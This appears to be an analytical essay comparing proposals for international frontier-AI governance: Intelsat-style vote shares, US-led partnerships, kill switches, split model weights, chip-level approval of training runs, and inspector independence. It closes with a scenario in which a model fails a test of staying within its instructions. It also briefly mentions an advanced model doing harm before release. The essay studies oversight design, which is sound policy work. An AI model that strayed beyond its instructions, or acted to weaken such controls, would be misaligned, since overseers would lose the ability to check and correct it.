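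In Belfield's proposed partnership, the US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies and the companies. The proposal would not ban private developers from developing frontier AI, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. A separate International AI Agency could inspect the partnership and the organisations in each country that received its models. But the agency would also have a duty to promote frontier AI and spread its benefits, so delaying the partnership's model would set back part of the agency's own work.

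Ho and colleagues divide the work among four institutions. The Frontier AI Collaborative would supply the models, and the Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The other two are the AI Safety Project and a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the science. They consider merging some of these, such as the commission and the safety project, but don't suggest merging the Collaborative with the governance organisation. Those two would still share an interest, because the governance organisation would have less to offer new members if the Collaborative's technology fell behind.

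Open global investment leaves development to one or more companies that sell shares worldwide. Foreign governments, pension funds and individuals could buy them, perhaps with a 20 per cent limit for any one country. The host country's government would set safety rules and could block a model, but would promise not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes. The American industry is already fairly close to this arrangement, especially since Anthropic listed on the stock market.

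| Design | Who builds | Who oversees | May others build at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | The consortium's own scientists | The consortium stops itself if it cannot prove a model safe | No |
| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | Companies under contract | A board of member governments | Members only with the project's approval; other countries lose AI trade if they try |
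| US-led allied partnership | Governments and companies together | The US government, with a separate inspection agency | Yes, if they can get the chips |
| Four institutions | The Collaborative, or companies it pays | A separate governance organisation and national regulators | Yes, under common standards |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | The host government | Yes, though a version with one leading company would hinder its rivals |

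### What Intelsat achieved

MacAskill based his model on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives a sympathetic history of Intelsat and argues for the comparison.

In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites but was losing the wider space race to the Soviet Union. The American telephone company AT&T planned a satellite network that would mainly have served rich countries, but the US government wanted a worldwide system that would win friends in developing countries. In 1962 Congress set up a company, COMSAT, to work with other nations. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat.

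Members put in capital, paid for what they used and received a return on their investment. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to make the satellites. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Intersputnik, the Soviet rival, started in 1971 and stayed small.

A member's votes depended on its use of the system, which Intelsat at first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of other members holding 12.5 per cent. On some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if those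 three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat also changed satellite technology. AT&T was working on satellites that moved across the sky, which required a larger fleet and expensive ground stations. The US government successfully pushed for satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because these could serve developing countries with simpler ground equipment. The government steered the industry by deciding what Intelsat would buy, while private companies built the satellites. This supports public purchasing and weakens the claim that a body has to build a technology to steer it.

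The United States later gave up some control. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent, and COMSAT handed over management by 1979. Domestic and regional satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat, followed by fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after the developed countries lost interest in keeping it public.

This history shows that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control when it wants something from its partners. It is weaker evidence about whether a joint project would show restraint, because a faulty satellite mostly costs its owners money, whereas a faulty AI model could harm people who have no vote in the project.

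The handover may also be hard to repeat. In 1964 all the parties expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a poor deal and wait for a better one. MacAskill's treaty would similarly set permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI might make the United States much stronger than its partners, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence.

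### Counting the votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill divides the shares in the project like this:

- 52 per cent for the United States;
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the project's rules on training and aggression;
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other members, including companies.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the basic values that developers train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

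Suppose governments buy the whole 23 per cent, so that every share carries a vote. Everyone except the United States then has 48 per cent, well short of two-thirds, which means that the United States can veto any major decision. To pass one, it needs about 14.7 per cent from others. If all eight of the other founders agree, the total is

52 + 15 = 67 per cent,

which exceeds two-thirds by a third of a percentage point. If a single founder with an average share refuses, the total falls to about 65.1 per cent and the United States has to find votes outside the founding group. Any four of the other founders can also block a major decision, however many votes it has, because no more than five founders would then support it.

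Companies and individuals may buy shares but can't vote, which changes the count. If they hold the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares count, 77 per cent of the shares remain, and the American portion of the vote is

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent.

The United States then has two-thirds by itself. It reaches that level once private investors hold 22 of the 23 per cent, and the same is true at the start, before the project has sold any of these shares.

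| Who holds the 23 per cent | American share of the vote | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 52% | 67% |
| Half governments, half companies | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 87% |

The other founders would still have some protection, because the United States would need the support of five of them to reach the required six. But this requirement appears only in the main proposal. The draft treaty in the appendix requires just two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include enforcement and amendments. Under that wording, a US government with 67.5 per cent of the votes could release a model even if every ally objected, and could then amend the treaty.

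MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, and this one is probably an oversight. The drafters could correct it by writing the six-founder rule into the treaty. They could also keep the American vote at 52 per cent, the figure in the proposal's summary, regardless of what happened to the other shares. Intelsat's rule was harder to undermine than either share count because it required a set amount of support from countries other than the United States, a requirement that no sale of shares to companies could have cancelled.

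Which decisions count as ordinary also matters. Neither list of major decisions includes starting the next training run or using an unreleased model inside the project to speed up research, unless the members treat that use as deployment. Yet an advanced model can do harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The draft treaty would have developers follow a responsible scaling policy that members approve by a two-thirds vote. That policy could cover these cases if the members made it strict enough.

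### Protecting the project from its strongest member

Voting rules restrain a government only while it obeys them. MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the project's data centres once it had AGI. He thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. His physical safeguards are meant to make those checks hold if one government tries to seize control, but they would not make the members judge their own model more strictly.

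The project's data centres would be spread across several countries, with half its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the US government seized its half, the others would still have theirs. But half might be plenty to run a finished model, and the companies MacAskill suggests hiring, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American-owned, so the United States could keep much of the staff as well as the machines.

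Training a single model across several sites may also take longer. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. At the lower figure, a three-month run would take about five months, using up a two-month lead. The slowdown may be different for large models. The project could avoid it by training each model at one site, but then whoever controlled that site would have the newest model. Belfield prefers to put the partnership's computers in the United States, where they would be easier to secure but also easier for the US government to seize.

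**Shared kill switches.** The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If any leader could act alone, an enemy would need to bribe, threaten or deceive only one. If each leader had a 1 per cent chance each year of shutting the project down by mistake or under pressure, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9 per cent a year. If several leaders had to agree, false alarms would be rarer, but a government seizing the data centres would have more time to disconnect the switches.

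Whoever holds the shutdown switch may also be reluctant to use it. A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path*, a plan to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, suspected that a company would be slow to trigger a shutdown that cost it a lot of money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. Founding governments with shares in the project would share some of a company's reluctance. A regulator without shares would not have that reason to hesitate, but the threat of an enormous damages claim might give it another.

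**Divided model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The project would encrypt them and give each of the nine founders a part, so that six would have to agree before anyone could unlock the whole. This could protect a model in storage quite well. But the weights change constantly during training, and a computer has to use them whenever the model runs, so someone in control of the machines at those times might be able to copy them. MacAskill includes this safeguard only if it proves technically feasible.

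Belfield describes a control that would take effect earlier. Manufacturers could design chips that begin a large training run only after every party has approved it with a coded signature. Each party could then veto a run before there was a model to steal. The engineering would take years, and older chips would lack the feature, so a government with a large stock of them could still train a model alone. Giving allies a veto would also reduce the final authority that Belfield expects the United States to keep.

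### Inspectors with their own money

A conflict of interest requires a different safeguard, because nine governments that share a project's profits may all want to believe that its model is safe. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a proposal that would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Once a model passed an early-warning threshold, independent experts would have to approve its safety case before the developer could continue training or deploy it, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

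The experts could still become captured if they relied on the developer for evidence, contracts or future jobs. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers at AI companies could hold second appointments at the international safety project, so that they stay close to the technology they study. These appointments would help the project keep up with new methods, but they would be a poor way to staff an inspectorate, because inspectors would be judging their other employer.

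Secrecy can weaken inspection further. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium's scientists to work in separate groups, face prison for disclosing classified information, and be banned from similar work after they leave. These rules would make theft harder, but they would also make it very risky for a scientist who thinks colleagues have hidden a bad test result to tell an outsider. The treaty would therefore have to give inspectors security clearance and give staff a legal right to speak to them.

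Inspectors also need budgets and jobs that the developer's supporters can't easily threaten, mainly to guard against capture. The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow for a joint laboratory, a separate agency for standards and monitoring, and a council for the main political decisions. If the council set both budgets, governments impatient for results could underfund the agency in favor of the laboratory.

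An inspection agency could receive a fixed percentage of the project's spending. One per cent of a project as expensive as Leicht's would be $1.25 billion a year, about fourteen times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. But the agency's income would then grow with the project, giving inspectors a reason to favour a larger one. A fixed sum for several years would avoid this, but could leave the agency short of money if development sped up.

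Choosing inspectors needs similar care. If it were an ordinary decision in MacAskill's project, the United States could select all of them with its 52 per cent share. Countries with few or no shares could choose them instead, for a single long term, with dismissal only for proven misconduct. But those countries might want to slow the project down, or might trade a friendly appointment for cheaper access to its models. The limit on dismissal would also help only if a court would enforce it quickly against a powerful government.

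### A failed test with a rival two months behind

Suppose a project's newest model fails a test of whether it stays within its instructions. The repair will take three months and hold up all other development, and a rival is two months behind. If the rival keeps working, it will be one month ahead when the repair is finished.

| Design | Who decides | On what information | Who loses by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
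| Multinational AGI Consortium | The consortium, under a rule to stop | Its own tests, behind strict secrecy | Members waiting for the benefits |
| Intelsat for AGI | The members, if the question is whether to release | The contractor's results and those of any inspectors | Shareholders, above all the United States |
| US-led allied partnership | The US government, after consulting others | The partnership's tests and possibly the agency's inspections | The US government, its allies and the companies |
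| Four institutions | The Collaborative, unless a regulator enforces the common standards | Whatever monitoring the members have accepted | The Collaborative's funders and the countries it serves |
| Open global investment | The company, unless the host government blocks it | The company's tests and what the law makes it disclose | Shareholders around the world |

The consortium has the clearest instruction, because it must stop building if it can't prove its model safe. A rival in any member country would also be breaking the law, so governments could cut off its computing power and give the consortium time to fix its model. They couldn't do this to a large country that had refused to join. The consortium's leaders might then argue that a slightly faulty model in their hands was safer than a foreign one, and outsiders would struggle to check this claim if the evidence was secret.

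The voting rules in MacAskill's project make it easier to block a model's release than to approve it. Release requires two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders, while the United States or any four other founders can block it. Most founders would also lose little money from a delay. If a delay cost shareholders $10 billion in profit, the American government would lose $5.2 billion, but the other founders would lose less than $200 million each on average.

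However, those four founders would have to defy the United States, which most of the eight depend on for military protection. They might also learn of the failure late, because the contractor would see the result first and could lose its contract over it. The American majority could decide alone whether to keep training, unless the scaling policy forbade it. MacAskill hopes to avoid such a close race by paying for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

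The allies in Belfield's partnership could object or leave, but they would probably have no vote. If they left, they would lose access to the model, and leaving might take longer than the two months available. The inspection agency could report the failure. Its strongest sanction would be to have countries withhold advanced chips from anyone who broke the rules, but this would work badly against the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers could put more pressure on the United States, if they were willing to quarrel with their main protector.

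Belfield's plan has a compensating advantage, because the partnership would produce risk assessments and test results that it could show to a rival in edited form. The United States might use these to prove that it had paused and ask the rival to do the same. If the rival also stopped for three months, the partnership would keep its two-month lead. This would require some way to verify the rival's pause, and a rival about to take the lead would have a strong reason to refuse.

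Ho and colleagues' separate standard-setter could deal with both developers if their countries had adopted its rules. National regulators would then have to hold back the Collaborative's model, and the rival's too if it also failed the test. Neither developer could gain by skipping the test. But Ho and colleagues warn that international bodies usually set standards slowly, and a test designed for last year's models might miss the fault. Regulators would also have no power over a rival in a country that had not adopted the rules.

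Under open global investment, the government that decides whether to block the model has no laboratory of its own to protect, but it would still face strong lobbying from shareholders. Wide ownership gives rich and powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the company against seizure, and they would have the same reason to oppose a costly delay. The government might also own shares or be counting on the tax revenue. It could resist this pressure more easily if there were several leading companies, because customers could use another company's model during the repair.

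All five designs would benefit if a failed test automatically stopped further training and release, and if restarting required approval from inspectors with no shares in the project. The American majority in MacAskill's project could not then continue by calling the matter an ordinary decision. The governments would need to agree on the test and the passing mark before the model was trained, when none of them would know how it would score.
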